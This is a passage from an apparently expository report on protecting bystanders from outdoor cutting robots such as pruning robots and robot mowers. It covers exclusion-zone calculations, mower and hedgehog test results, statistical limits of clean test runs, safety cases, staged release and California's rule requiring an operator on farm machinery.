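Ohio State University Extension tells everyone on a pruning site, including observers, to wear a hard hat, goggles, hearing protection, a fluorescent vest, cut-resistant trousers and safety boots. A walker in ordinary clothes has none of this, so a falling branch is likely to injure them more severely. They are also harder for the robot to detect without the vest.

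Workers know what the machine does, and an employer can discipline those who ignore the rules. Passers-by may never have seen a pruning robot, and they may reasonably feel that it is in their way. Forest Research, a British government research agency, says employers must plan how to manage members of the public who approach a forestry site.

Some bystanders can't follow instructions. A toddler can't read a sign, and a dog may run after a falling twig. The dog's owner may have read the sign and intended to obey it, but will probably go in after the dog. Other people come closer out of curiosity, and a robot with a saw is more interesting to watch than a man on a ladder.

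### Fruit pickers and visitors

The University of Lincoln has studied how trained and untrained people affect the risk from an outdoor robot. With Saga Robotics, it developed robots that carry fruit, pick it, or treat plants with ultraviolet light. A project from 2020 to 2022 aimed to define safety requirements for these robots, according to the Lincoln Centre for Autonomous Systems.

In *Probabilistic model-checking of collaborative robots*, Guevara, Khalid and colleagues (2024) calculated how often such robots would injure someone if parts of their safety system failed. They used the same kind of model as the later strawberry study by Adam and colleagues, but gave pickers and visitors different behaviour. A picker who has called the robot starts by standing still, knows the danger and can direct the robot with gestures. A visitor in the polytunnel walks towards the robot until they understand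 its lights and voice messages, then moves away. A visitor who never understands these signals keeps approaching until the robot stops or injures them.

The next table gives the probability of at least one injury to a visitor over a whole five-row job of ultraviolet treatment, given a 10% chance of a visitor at each opportunity.

| Quality of the rest of the safety system | Visitors fail to understand the alerts 10% of the time | Visitors never understand the alerts |
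|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 10.9% | 61.3% |
| Regular | 17.2% | 61.3% |
| Worst | 25.7% | 61.3% |

If visitors never understand the alerts, better detection makes no difference. This is partly because the model counts anyone who comes within 7 m of the working lamp, even briefly, as injured, so detection can only help by setting off an alert before the person gets that close. The 61.3% figure is what one would expect if there were nine 10% chances of a visitor turning up and the robot injured every visitor who did (1 − 0.9⁹). The percentages therefore don't indicate real injury rates, but they show how much a safety plan can depend on strangers understanding a light or a recorded voice. Guevara and colleagues note that even pickers may not speak the language of the recording. They conclude that the farm has to control access to the polytunnels during treatment, because perfect detection is unrealistic.

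Training didn't always lower the risk. Assuming an unplanned encounter was certain, when a fruit-carrying robot failed to detect people more than 3.6 m away, the probability of a collision was about 31% with trained workers and 29% with visitors. The workers' risk was slightly higher because they have to get close to the robot to load trays.

Warnings that sound whether or not the robot has detected anyone also worked well in the model. The robot sounds one when it changes rows, because it then moves sideways, outside its sensors' view. With these warnings, the number of injuries hardly changed even when the robot completely failed to detect people early at the end of a row. The footpath robot could also sound a warning before every cut, although residents might object to the noise.

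Pickers are a poor guide to how passers-by will behave. They are adults at work who meet the same robot every day and have some reason to cooperate with it, and the rows limit where they and the robot can go. Lincoln's safety policy requires basic training even for visitors, which a council can't give to everyone who uses a path. The model's visitors aren't a reliable guide either, because the researchers assumed their behaviour rather than observing it. The model is too pessimistic in making every visitor walk straight at the robot, since most people on a footpath want to get past it. But it includes no running children, and it assumes visitors always stop or move away once they understand the danger, which a teenager showing off to friends might not do.

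### Children injured by ordinary mowers

Better evidence on how children behave comes from machines with a human driver. *Pediatric lawn mower-related injuries and contributing factors for bystander injuries* (Jennissen, Krupp and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of members and followers of two Facebook pages for people affected by mower accidents. The survey collected usable reports, mostly from parents, on 140 children injured by riding mowers. Of these children, 97 (69%) were bystanders and 33 were passengers.

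| Bystanders with a known answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Under five years old | 71% |
| Mower was moving backwards | 77% |
| Child had ridden on a mower before | 73% |
| Injury led to amputation or permanent disability | 97% |

Typically, the child ran up to the mower from behind while the driver was backing up. The child then slipped or the mower knocked them over, and the blades caught them. The driver was concentrating on mowing and often could not hear the child over the engine. In nearly half of the bystander cases, the driver was the child's father or stepfather.

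Someone was supervising most of the children. On average, that person was also looking after one other child. Respondents often described a lapse too brief for anyone to have reacted in time, for example while the adult was carrying groceries inside or talking to someone. In some cases, the person driving the mower was also supervising the child.

Jennissen and colleagues suspect that rides teach small children to see the mower as a toy. This is plausible, because many respondents said that the child was coming for a ride when the accident happened. But the survey had no comparison group of uninjured children. If 73% of all small children in families with riding mowers get rides, the same figure in the survey is not evidence that rides lead to accidents.

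The sample is also heavily weighted towards severe accidents, because people join such groups after an amputation. Jennissen and colleagues cite an earlier study in which reversing caused only 0.8% of mower injuries. The survey therefore helps explain how a small child gets under a mower, but it can't show how often this happens.

Children running up to a mower were a known hazard. In 2003, an American industry standard was changed so that riding mowers would stop cutting in reverse, mainly to protect bystanders. Most mowers built since have an override that lets the driver mow backwards, and some types are exempt. Respondents reported that someone had deactivated the safety feature in eight of the reversing accidents, and that the mower did not have it in nine. These accidents, like the Austrian ones with robot mowers, count against the narrow version of the claim that the main danger comes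 from hazards nobody listed.

A robot removes some causes of injury to bystanders. It has no driver who might forget to look back, and if it has sensors on all sides, it can monitor the ground behind it as closely as the ground ahead. It also has no seat and no driver to offer a child a ride, although a child could still climb onto a low, slow machine.

Other causes remain. Small children still move faster than adults expect, and the adults with them still get distracted. A crew under time pressure can still switch off a safety function that keeps interrupting the work. The robot may also attract children, who could make a game of approaching it to make it stop. If so, a reliable stop would wrongly teach them that the machine is safe to approach, as a ride on a mower does. I know of no study that has tested this with cutting robots. Filming a robot with a dummy saw for a few afternoons would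 be a cheap way to start.

### Drawing the exclusion zone

Keeping people away also protects them from falling branches, which the robot cannot stop once they are loose. HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, lists a tree-work case in which a falling tree seriously injured a member of the public.

Suppose the council mounts the footpath robot's arm on a mast so that it can cut a branch 4 m above the path, and the gripper fails. The branch falls for

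t = √(2h/g) = √(2 × 4 / 9.8) ≈ 0.9 s

and lands at almost 9 m/s. A walker covers 1.4 m in that time. Air resistance slows a leafy branch slightly, which gives people more time to walk underneath it.

A stop command cannot stop a falling branch, so the zone must be clear before the final cut. The zone must also extend more than 1.4 m around the landing area, because the robot's last chance to prevent the fall comes before the branch breaks free. The robot would have to detect a person on the path at least 2.4 s before impact to allow for its 0.5 s reaction time, the chain's 1.0 s run-down and the fall itself.

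The radius of the zone, measured from the parked robot, is then

r = R + L + Z + v × 2.4 s

R is the arm's reach (2.0 m), L is the branch's length (2.5 m), Z is the position error (0.3 m) and v is the person's speed. The branch's whole length counts because the branch can land on one end and topple in any direction. All values are illustrative.

| Person approaching | Covered during the fall | Covered in 2.4 s | Radius of the zone |
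|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, 1.6 m/s | 1.4 m | 3.8 m | 8.6 m |
| Running child, 3.0 m/s | 2.7 m | 7.2 m | 12.0 m |
| Cyclist, 6.0 m/s | 5.4 m | 14.4 m | 19.2 m |

The 5.45 m detection distance calculated earlier is enough for the saw to stop before a walker reaches it, but it is 3.2 m too short to protect the walker from the falling branch. If the branch comes loose just as a walker crosses the 5.45 m line, the walker can be within reach of the branch 0.4 s later, when the branch has fallen less than a metre. If the robot stops at the last moment and leaves the branch hanging, the zone has to stay clear until someone brings the branch down.

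Published distances for tree work vary with the job. For pruning, the trade magazine ArborTIMES (2025) measures the distance from the drip line, the outer edge of the crown. For felling, ArborTIMES and Ohio State University Extension both give a distance of twice the tree's height. Forestry and Land Scotland warns visitors of a 90 m risk zone around harvesters, the vehicles that fell trees and cut them into logs. The next table applies these distances to an imaginary tree 8 m tall, with a crown that extends 3 m from the trunk.

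| Work | Guidance | Distance for this tree |
|---|---|---|
| Pruning | 10 feet (3 m) beyond the drip line | 6 m from the trunk |
| Removing the tree | 20 feet (6 m) beyond the drip line | 9 m from the trunk |
| Felling | Twice the tree's height | 16 m from the trunk |
| Working with a harvester | Fixed risk zone | 90 m from the machine |

The pruning distance is close to 5.45 m, but the two are based on different assumptions. The cones mark the area where something might fall, and the crew keeps people behind them. The robot's distance allows for a person who keeps walking while the saw stops. If a barrier holds people back, the footpath robot's zone no longer needs to allow for walking and shrinks from 8.6 m to about 5 m. On an open path, the robot needs the full 8.6 m.

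These calculations don't cover pieces of a broken chain, which can fly much further than a branch falls. The robot needs a shield to stop them, because a council can't keep everyone 90 m away each time it trims a hedge in a town park.

### Keeping the zone empty

Closing the path is the strongest measure, because it keeps people away without anyone having to notice them. It also protects against hazards that nobody listed. If the robot pulls a washing line down across a closed path, no cyclist should be there to hit it. A closure fails when someone is already on the path or comes through a garden gate halfway along, so a crew member has to walk the whole stretch before the saw starts. It also fails when people ignore it. Forestry and Land Scotland closes or diverts routes during felling but still asks visitors not to try to pass a working harvester.

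Barriers around the robot leave the rest of the path open, but the crew has to move them as the work advances. If each position covers 20 m, a 2 km path needs 100 positions. At ten minutes a move, the crew would spend almost 17 hours on fences and will be tempted to leave gaps. Many crews instead use cones and tape, which ArborTIMES recommends for marking the drop zone. Adults will usually respect the tape, but a three-year-old or a dog can go under it. A barrier can also force people off the path and into traffic.

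Unlike a fence, a lookout can talk to people. A lookout can also guess that a child is about to run. In ordinary tree work, ground staff have other duties too. HSE's *Aerial work* tells them to watch the climbers, anticipate their needs and pass up tools, while keeping ropes clear of the public. It suggests considering a dedicated ground worker for each climber on busy sites. A robot has no climber to look after, so its lookout could watch the path the whole time. But attention fades when little happens, and a lookout who takes three seconds to respond, as people did in Nunoo's sprayer trials, is too slow for a cyclist. A bend in the path may also need two lookouts. It would be safer if the robot could make the final cut only while the lookout holds down a button, because a distracted lookout would then delay the work instead of endangering someone.

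Scheduling work for quiet hours reduces the number of people who come near the robot, but some still may. If one person an hour passes at 6 am and ten pass at noon, working at 6 am means a tenth as many encounters, but that one person may be a runner wearing headphones in poor light. Working during school hours offers limited protection, because 57% of the injured children in the mower survey were two to four years old, too young for school in most places. Just over half of the accidents happened between 2 and 6 pm, though that may only reflect when families mow.

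The robot can also delay each cut until no one is in the zone around it. The zone extends 8.6 m along the path in both directions, and a walker takes about 11 s to cross it. On a quiet path with ten walkers an hour arriving at random, someone is in the zone about 3% of the time, so only about two of the robot's 60 cuts an hour would have to wait. With 200 walkers an hour, the zone would be occupied about 45% of the time, and the council would do better to close the path. Waiting for a gap works only if the robot can see the whole zone, which it often can't beside a hedge.

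An automatic stop when someone enters the zone can protect that person from a running chain, but not from a branch that has already come loose. It also fails whenever the robot doesn't detect the person. If it stops the robot too often, the crew may disable it, as some owners did with the reversing feature on their mowers.

Signs are the weakest measure because they rely entirely on people reading and obeying them. The children at greatest risk can't read, and people who use the path regularly stop noticing a sign that has been up for weeks. A sign can still give an adult time to put a dog on a lead or take a child's hand, so it is worth having alongside a stronger measure.

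Combining these measures helps less than it would if they failed independently. A small child who runs ahead of a parent can pass the sign, go under the tape and stay too low for the scanner, all because of their size. At least one measure has to work for that child, such as a fence without gaps at the bottom or a lookout close enough to step in the way.

### What an instruction to the owner is worth

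Some manufacturers make customers responsible for keeping bystanders away. Roborock tells owners who use its robot mowers in a public space to close off the mowing area completely and put up signs that read "Warning! Automatic Lawnmower! Keep Away from the machine! Supervise Children!" The company also forbids children from being near the mower while it is running or switched on, and forbids anyone unfamiliar with the safety instructions from operating or interacting with it.

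Almost everyone on an open footpath is unfamiliar with the instructions, so an owner could follow the advice to keep such people away only by closing the path. The advice is sound and requires the strongest of the site measures, but the owner then has to supply the fence, staff and attention that make the machine safe.

An instruction to keep children away from the mower lowers the risk only as far as owners follow it. If 80% of owners always follow it and 20% never do, total exposure falls to a fifth, but the children of that 20% are as exposed as before. Their safety depends entirely on the mower's sensors and blade stop, so the manufacturer can't use the instruction to justify a weaker blade stop.

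The history of ordinary mowers gives little reason to expect near-perfect compliance. Most safety guidelines recommend keeping young children indoors during mowing, yet Jennissen and colleagues report that the rate of mower injuries in the United States has hardly changed in 40 years, despite stricter safety requirements for the machines. The advice may still have prevented some injuries, since nobody knows what the rate would have been without it. But a family has to follow it every week for years, and the survey describes accidents that took only a moment's inattention.

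An instruction is more likely to reduce risk when it goes to an organisation that can carry it out and check that it has done so. If the manual for the footpath robot requires a closed path, the council can assign a crew, buy fences and refuse to start the saw until someone has walked the stretch. The closure lowers the risk, so the council's safety assessment should credit the closure, not the instruction in the manual. The manufacturer of a garden mower should assume that some owners will never read the manual, and should assess whether the mower is still acceptably safe with a child on the lawn.

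## Testing, and how much it proves about unforeseen events

A robot's sensors have to be tested before anyone relies on them to protect a child on the lawn, but a test shows only how the machine copes with situations that somebody thought to stage. For example, robot mowers had been on sale in Europe for years before researchers systematically tested what they do to hedgehogs, which often visit lawns.

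### Mowers and dead hedgehogs

Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues (2021), in *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level*, drove 18 models of robot mower at hedgehogs that had died in Danish rescue centres. They used four weight classes, from dependent young under 200 g to large adults. They laid each animal on its side with its back to the mower, then its belly, and finally stood it facing the mower. That made 12 trials per model and 216 in all, most of them in a Swedish garden in August 2020.

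No mower detected a hedgehog without touching it, including the models with cameras or ultrasonic sensors. Many turned away after a light nudge and did no harm, but others drove over the animal. In some of these cases the blades stopped when the front of the mower lifted, and in others they caused injuries ranging from small punctures to a partial decapitation. No model detected the young under 200 g, although some mowers passed over them without visible damage because the animals were lower than the blades. The team had set the blades to their highest position, which may have spared some of them.

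A second study, *Testing the Impact of Robotic Lawn Mowers on European Hedgehogs (Erinaceus europaeus)* (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023), tested 19 models, again with dead animals. This time the hedgehogs weighed 250 to 600 g, like young animals that have just left their mothers, and the team tried six positions. Only two manufacturers, Husqvarna and STIHL, supplied mowers, and 17 of the 19 models ran in a test hall at Husqvarna's headquarters.

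In one trial, a mower turned away without touching the hedgehog. When the researchers repeated the trial, the same model drove over the animal. They suspect that the mower had first reacted to something larger in the background, such as the camera filming the test. If they had run the trial only once, they might have reported that the mower detects hedgehogs at a distance.

The two studies differ on which designs are safer. The first found less harm from mowers with pivoting blades, which fold back when they hit something hard, and from those with skid plates or front-wheel drive. The second found no clear effect of any of these features. The first analysis treated all trials as independent, although each machine was used in 12 of them, so a few safe or dangerous models could make their blade type appear to matter. The second allowed for differences between models, but only two of its mowers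 had fixed blades and none had a camera.

The chance of injury rose with the hedgehog's height up to about 7 cm and then fell, so a test that used only a large dummy could make a mower look safer than it is.

Rasmussen and colleagues propose a standard test with two sizes of dummy, one 7 cm high and the other at least 10 cm. They recommend at least 50 trials to characterise a mower, which their protocol rounds up to 60 for each dummy, with 20 in each of three positions. A mower can be labelled "safe for hedgehogs" only if it does no more than nudge or tip the dummy in all 120 trials. It cannot have the label if it drives over a dummy even once, and it fails the test if its blades damage one.

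The three positions come partly from an experiment in which 50 live hedgehogs faced a mower without blades (Rasmussen, Schrøder and colleagues, 2023, *Facing Danger*). The animals reacted in seven ways. The most common posture, in 43% of cases, was standing with the snout tucked in, but the team had placed every hedgehog in that posture at the start. For most animals, the mower stopped half a metre away. It would have taken another 1.3 s to reach them, and nobody knows what they would have done in that time.

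The proposed test leaves out hedgehogs that run away. It also leaves out curled-up ones, because a rigid dummy can't curl. These are sensible simplifications, but the label would cover only the encounters a dummy can imitate.

### What the mower standard tests

The international safety standard for robot mowers, IEC's *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2021), deals mainly with people and the machine itself. It specifies test probes shaped like the feet of a standing and a kneeling child, and another for fingers. It also covers thrown objects and the sensors that detect an obstruction, lifting, tilting or a rollover. The lift and obstruction sensors are probably what stopped the blades on top of a hedgehog. The standard has no hedgehog test, so Rasmussen's team wants to add one to the European version.

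According to its introduction, the standard also covers abnormal situations "that can be expected in practice". Somebody therefore has to expect a situation before it can become a test, and even tests for contact with children took time to be added. The 2017 edition revised the requirements for how quickly the blades must stop and added a test for a standing child's foot, according to IEC. The next year, the German consumer association Stiftung Warentest tested eight mowers with dummy feet. All eight detected the feet of a standing child, but two drove over those of a crawling child, The Star (2018) reported. CENELEC's *EN 50636-2-107:2015/A2:2020* (2020), an amendment to the European standard, includes a test for a kneeling child. The dates don't prove that the consumer test prompted the amendment.

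Passing the standard doesn't prove that a mower is safe. *Robot mower tested by "Stiftung Warentest"* (Jungfer, 2024) reports that in 2024 seven of eight mowers met the European requirement for children's feet, but Stiftung Warentest applied stricter criteria and marked all eight down. In *Robot mower tested* (2025), a test by the German magazine *selbst ist der Mann*, one of eight mowers failed because of safety problems.

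Newer mowers may be better at avoiding hedgehogs. In *Igel vor Mährobotern wirksam schützen*, a Green party motion in the German parliament, Ebner, Mayer and colleagues (2026) report that five models in a 2025 German test did not avoid hedgehogs reliably. They add that the latest tests show substantial progress, especially in mowers that combine cameras with laser sensors. They are arguing for new rules and give no detection rates, so the motion is weak evidence of how large the progress is. They also note that Germany still has no standard procedure for testing mowers with hedgehogs.

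Buyers can't compare manufacturers' figures without a common test. For instance, the ranges at which the Nomad mower is said to detect adults and children remain its maker's claim until someone else measures them. Even an honest figure depends on the number of trials and on how the test dummies were dressed and placed.

### What a clean run proves

Suppose a mower gets through 50 trials without hurting the dummy. If its true chance of a hit is p in each trial, the chance of 50 clean trials in a row is

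(1 − p)^50

The chance of a clean run falls to 5% when p is about 5.8%, or one hedgehog hit in every 17. Statisticians call 5.8% the upper limit at 95% confidence, and dividing 3 by the number of trials gives nearly the same figure. The true rate may be far lower, even zero, but the trials can't rule out any rate below the limit.

| Clean trials | Highest hit rate they leave plausible |
|---|---|
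| 6 (the six positions in the second hedgehog study) | 39% |
| 12 (one mower in the first hedgehog study) | 22% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 60 (one dummy size in the proposed test) | 4.9% |
| 120 (the whole proposed test) | 2.5% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

The limits assume that the trials fairly represent real encounters, but trials at a few fixed positions do not. Rasmussen and colleagues chose 50 trials because, in simulated series of 25 to 150, the estimates became only slightly more precise beyond 50. Fifty trials are therefore reasonable for telling a bad mower from a good one, but too few to show that a mower is harmless.

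The same limit applies to the kiwifruit robot that stopped for a reflective vest in all 50 attempts, since a robot that fails almost 6% of the time could still get that result. A manufacturer that claims its robot detects 99% of children would need 299 trials without a miss to support the claim, or 473 with one miss.

For a machine in use, we count hours of operation instead of trials. If injuries happen at random at a rate of r per hour, the chance of none in T hours is e^(−rT), which falls to 5% when rT is about 3. The footpath robot works 1,000 hours a year, so even if it injures nobody in its first year, its true rate could still be an average of three injuries a year.

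To show that the injury rate is below one per million hours, the builders would need to run the robots for about 3 million hours without an injury. A fleet of 100 robots, each working 2,000 hours a year, would take 15 years to do this. If the fleet injured one person in that time, the builders would need about 4.7 million hours in total, which would take almost 24 years.

These calculations assume that conditions stay the same, which is unlikely over 15 years. The builders will change the software many times, and each change could introduce a new fault. Chains and sensors wear out. The robots may also move to busier places. For example, the footpath robot meets ten people an hour, or 10,000 people in 1,000 hours. If it injures none of them, the true rate could still plausibly be three injuries per 10,000 encounters. On a path with 200 people an hour, that rate would mean 60 injuries in 1,000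 hours.

Builders can speed up testing by staging encounters. If a child-sized dummy crosses the robot's path every two minutes, 3,000 runs take 100 hours. If there are no misses, these runs show that the robot misses this dummy less than once in 1,000 runs under the test conditions. But builders can stage only situations they have thought of, and they may not think of a washing line tied to a branch. Situations that nobody has listed can be tested only during ordinary work, where they may come up once in 100 hours.

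### Estimating what has not yet turned up

A log of the robot's difficulties can indicate how many new kinds to expect. Suppose supervisors have stepped in 500 times, and someone has sorted these interventions by type, such as "dog lead across the path" or "bar jammed in wet wood". Forty of the interventions were the only one of their type. The *Good-Turing estimate*, which bears the names of the mathematicians I. J. Good and Alan Turing, gives the chance that the next intervention will be of a new type:

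P(new) ≈ N₁ / N = 40 / 500 = 8%

N₁ is the number of types seen exactly once, and N is the total number of interventions. If we remove one of the 500 interventions at random, its type is missing from the other 499 only if it was one of the 40 that occurred once. The next intervention is in much the same position as the removed one, so its chance of being a new type is about 40/500, or 8%.

If the 500 interventions took place over 1,000 hours, there is one every two hours on average, and a new type occurs about every 25 hours. A council could use this figure to decide whether the robot still needs someone beside it.

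Testers can also use the estimate to check the heavy-tail argument. In the earlier invented example, about 30 unlisted situations occur in 3,000 hours. If there are ten possible kinds, only one or two of the 30 should be of a kind that occurs just once, but if there are 10,000 kinds, nearly all 30 should be.

The estimate covers only logged events. If the robot mistakes a person's forearm for a branch and the person pulls away before anybody notices the error, no intervention is logged. A robot that makes many unnoticed errors could therefore have a short list of rare error types that makes it look safer than it is. Someone would have to review a random sample of ordinary recordings to find out how much the log misses.

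The result also depends on how finely reviewers sort the interventions. One reviewer may file a poodle, a greyhound and a dog in a coat under "dog", while another gives each its own type. If the first reviewer has 10 types that appear only once and the second has 80, the same 500 interventions give estimates of 2% and 16%. Builders should set the sorting rules before they look at the log and base the types on the response needed, so that two dogs that require the same stop can share a type.

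The estimate is reliable only if future events come from the same mix as past ones, so a log from summer is weak evidence about the first week of leaf fall. Events must also occur independently. One storm can cause 50 interventions for fallen branches, which raises N but not N₁ and makes the share of new types look smaller than it is.

Repairs distort the estimate in the opposite direction. If the builders permanently fix each problem after it first occurs, no type appears twice, so N₁ equals N and the estimate is always 100%, even for a robot that has become very reliable. In that case, the builders should instead track the hours between new types.

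Finally, the estimate counts a kite in a hedge and a child under the arm as one new type each, regardless of the danger. A low figure may be acceptable if past surprises were harmless, but it does not show that the next one will be harmless.

### A litter robot in a public park

*Benchmarking Robots for Everyday Environments* (Memmesheimer, Overbeck and colleagues, 2026) describes in detail what a safety test of a robot in a public park can include. The robot, made by the German company Angsa, is about waist-high and drives across lawns to find and suck up cigarette butts and bottle caps. It has no saw, but like a mower or a pruning robot it works among people who aren't familiar with it. Its assessors included experts from the research institute of Germany's statutory accident insurers and from the certification company TÜV SÜD.

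The panel tested the robot's safety in November 2024 on an artificial lawn in Stuttgart. Industrial test pieces represent adults at work, so the panel made its own to represent a standing and a squatting five-year-old, a hiking pole, and the thin chrome leg of a charcoal grill. The grill mattered because a robot that knocks one over could scatter embers near people.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Camera detects the test pieces | Worked "in most instances", but failed at least once with the grill leg |
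| Robot bumps into force-measuring devices at 0.3 m/s | The panel recorded the forces a leg would experience |
| Robot drives faster under remote control | Impact force above the acceptable level |
| Someone presses the emergency stop | Robot stopped immediately |

The camera is not part of the robot's rated safety functions, so only the bumper counts as protection if the robot reaches a person. That may be enough for a slow litter collector. The result under remote control matters for any robot, because a speed limit that applies only in autonomous mode does not protect people when a human takes over.

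The panel left out electrical safety because it could not test it during a one-day event. It also ran no safety tests when the robot moved to a real lawn in front of a Munich museum in May 2025, although its original plan included safety validation in the field. Memmesheimer and colleagues explain that the robots had not changed since the controlled tests, and that safety tests in real surroundings and long trials of any kind were beyond the project's scope.

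The first reason is weak, because the surroundings had changed even if the robot had not. In Munich, the robot missed litter because it steered around people, and it could not suck up some bottle caps that were stuck in the grass. If the real lawn affected how well it collected litter, it could also have affected how well it detected a squatting child. According to the paper, the robots were also under continuous development and nobody systematically recorded the software versions, so a reader can't check whether the robot in Munich was the same as the one in Stuttgart.

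Panel members found one possible hazard outside the safety tests. While judging how pleasant the robot was to be around, they noticed that it sometimes turned so quickly that people had to get out of its way. The safety tests had fixed pass/fail criteria, and none concerned turning. Letting people with no particular task walk around a machine may therefore reveal hazards that a checklist misses. A pruning robot should have a dummy saw while they do this.

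### Making the case from several kinds of evidence

No single test can show that a robot is safe, so engineers combine the evidence in a *safety case*, also called an assurance case. Abeywickrama and colleagues define it as a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system has a property such as safety. The regulators at their workshop wanted a safety case to cover fallback modes as well as normal work and to state its assumptions. They also asked for proof that operators can step in when necessary and that the safety system is independent of the AI.

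A short version for the footpath robot might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What could undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| Hardly anyone gets near the running saw | Crew records from closed paths | Garden gates that the crew overlooked |
| The robot stops for anyone who does | 3,000 runs with dummies | Clothes, postures or weather missing from the tests |
| A stop leaves the branch secure | Trials of the gripper at each stage of a cut | Rotten wood |
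| A supervisor can stop the saw | Timed drills | Tiredness or delayed video |

A safety case can support a claim of much lower risk than direct testing can. Suppose crew records show that one person gets through the barriers every 100 hours, and dummy tests show that the robot misses fewer than one person in 1,000. Together, these figures suggest that a missed person is near the saw less than once in 100,000 hours. The builders would need 300,000 hours without such an event to show this directly, compared with the 100 hours of dummy tests and perhaps 3,000 hours of crew records needed for the combined estimate.

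As with combined detectors, the saving shrinks if the two protections tend to fail together. If most of the people who get through are small children who crawl under the tape, and the robot misses one in 20 of them, a missed person is near the saw once in 2,000 hours, and the risk is at least 50 times as high. The crew should record how many people get through and who they are, and the builders should test the robot with dummies that resemble them.

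The people who write a safety case usually want the robot approved, so they tend to look for evidence in its favour. Someone else should try to refute each claim, and should have the authority to delay the release until the builders have answered. The builders should also update the case after every unexpected event. If the robot drags down a washing line, for example, they should retest the claim about a secure branch.

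Some evidence could also come from the robot while it works. University of York's *Safe Outdoor Robotics in Complex Environments* describes a project to continuously check whether an outdoor robot can still do its current task. If it can't, the software will switch to a more limited mode that engineers have verified in advance. The project has announced field trials on a solar farm but no results. Such checks could show when an assumption in the safety case is no longer true, as long as someone has written that assumption down.

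### Releasing the robot in stages

The regulators at the workshop also wanted robots tested in controlled or restricted places before wider use. In a *staged release*, the robot starts under close supervision and within narrow limits, which its owners widen as interventions become rarer. The stages and thresholds below are illustrative.

| Stage | Where the robot works | Supervision | Condition for moving on |
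|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fenced yard with dummies | Engineers | 3,000 runs without a miss |
| 2 | Path closed to the public | One person beside each robot | 1,000 hours with few interventions and none to prevent an injury |
| 3 | Quiet open path | A lookout who holds down a button for each cut | The same, over another 1,000 hours |
| 4 | Busier open path | A lookout, as before | No further stage planned |

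Each stage needs a rule for going back as well as for moving on. For example, the council could return the robot to closed paths if it ever cuts while a person is inside the exclusion zone, even if nobody is hurt.

A falling number of interventions may not mean that a robot is getting safer. If it needs 20 interventions in its first 1,000 hours and 10 in the next 1,000, the drop could be due to chance. Even at a constant rate, 30 interventions would split at least that unevenly about one time in ten. The count also falls if the crew chooses easier hedges or if supervisors stop paying attention. A supervisor who has come to trust the robot may let it finish a movement that would have worried them in the first week. The recordings can show whether the robot stayed farther from people or the supervisor just waited longer to intervene.

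Evidence from earlier stages also applies less well to a new stage. A thousand hours of testing on a closed path show how the robot cuts branches but include almost no encounters with strangers, so the builders know least about such encounters when they first open the path.

Critics can object that staged release makes the public part of an experiment. Workers in a trial know about it and can refuse, but a walker on an open path has not agreed to take part and may not know that the robot is being tested. A regulator's permit does not mean that the people nearby have consented. The death in Tempe happened during supervised testing of this kind, and the woman crossing the road depended on protections that were still being tested.

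Supporters can reply that every new machine has to be used near the public for a first time. Tests in yards and simulators can't include situations that nobody has imagined, so a robot that skips the stages will still encounter them, but with more units in use and fewer people watching. Delay also prolongs the danger to crews if they keep climbing trees in the meantime.

The reply is convincing only if something other than the unproven robot protects bystanders early on. A company testing a car on public roads can rarely arrange that, but a council can close a footpath and let the robot learn about washing lines and wet leaves with only its own staff nearby. The council should open the path during the trial only if a lookout has to approve each cut and residents have been told what is being tested and how to stop it. If the council can't afford a lookout, it should keep the path closed whenever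 the saw is running.

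## What the law requires of driverless machines and their supervisors

So far, the council in the example has chosen for itself whether to pay for a lookout, but the law can remove that choice. California requires a person at the controls of every farm machine that moves under its own power. The European Union, by contrast, allows a machine to work without constant attention, as long as it protects people by itself and a supervisor can stop it from a distance.

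### An operator at the controls

Section 3441(b) of California's workplace safety orders requires all self-propelled farm equipment in motion to "have an operator stationed at the vehicular controls". *Evaluation of Petition No. 596 to amend title 8 section 3441* (Berg, 2022) traces the rule to about 1960, and its current wording dates from 1977. According to the farm news outlet Agri-Pulse, the rule aimed to prevent rollovers and to stop drivers jumping off moving machines.

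The operator may ride somewhere other than the driver's seat if the controls are within reach. The rule also lets the operator of a machine that follows a furrow stay off it if the operator is within 10 feet (3 m) of the controls and has a good view of the route and of any employees nearby, and if the machine goes no faster than two miles an hour.

An orchard version of the pruning robot would be a poor fit for this exception. It drives at 1.0 m/s, which is slightly too fast, and it doesn't follow a furrow. An operator 3 m away would also be well within 5.45 m, the distance at which the robot has to stop its chain.

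### Monarch Tractor's petition

Manufacturers first asked for an exception for driverless machines in 2018. The Occupational Safety and Health Standards Board, which adopts the rules that the state agency Cal/OSHA enforces, refused in May 2019 because there was little research on the machines' safety. Monarch Tractor, a Californian maker of electric tractors that can drive themselves, renewed the request in December 2021 with petition 596.

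Monarch proposed that a manufacturer certify that its technology had passed two stages. In the first, the tractor would run for up to 500 hours or one year with an operator on board. In the second, it would run for another 500 hours, covering all four seasons, with nobody on board and an operator on site who received an alert whenever it detected an obstacle. A single close call would prevent it from moving to the next stage. Farms would put up signs at every entrance, and the tractor would have emergency stop buttons on both sides and at the rear. It would also have to stop completely before anyone got within 7 feet (2.1 m).

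The 7-foot distance was the same for every tool the tractor carried, which is too simple for a saw. The footpath robot's arm reaches 2.0 m, so a person 7 feet from its base could be 13 cm from the tip of the chain. The petition also set no time limit for stopping the tool itself.

Monarch took most of these conditions from a trial that was already running. In August 2021, Cal/OSHA had granted two vineyards a *variance*, or temporary permission to depart from the rule, for up to five years. According to *Petition File No. 596 Board Staff Evaluation* (Kernazitskas, 2022), the tractor in the trial gave an audible and visual alert when it detected employees 16 to 33 feet away, slowed down when they were 7 to 16 feet away, and stopped if they came closer.

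Monarch reported 590 hours of autonomous operation, with 40,498 detections of people and no injuries. Berg, who evaluated the petition for Cal/OSHA, considered this too little to conclude that the tractor was as safe as one with an operator. The data support that judgement, since the true injury rate could still plausibly be five per 1,000 hours even though none occurred in 590. The tractor probably counted many people repeatedly, because it averaged more than one detection a minute, and the count excludes anyone it failed to detect.

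Cal/OSHA staff found a more serious problem when they visited the trial in February 2022. The trial was meant to test whether the tractor would avoid workers, but someone had removed the workers from the field where it was driving, which may have been a sensible precaution.

The two staff evaluators disagreed about what to do next. Berg found the rule clear and recommended that the board deny the petition and let the trial finish. Kernazitskas, an engineer on the board's own staff, thought the rule might be ambiguous for machines whose controls are on a laptop or phone instead of on the vehicle. He recommended a committee to discuss matters such as emergency stops, sensor tests and benchmarks for detecting people.

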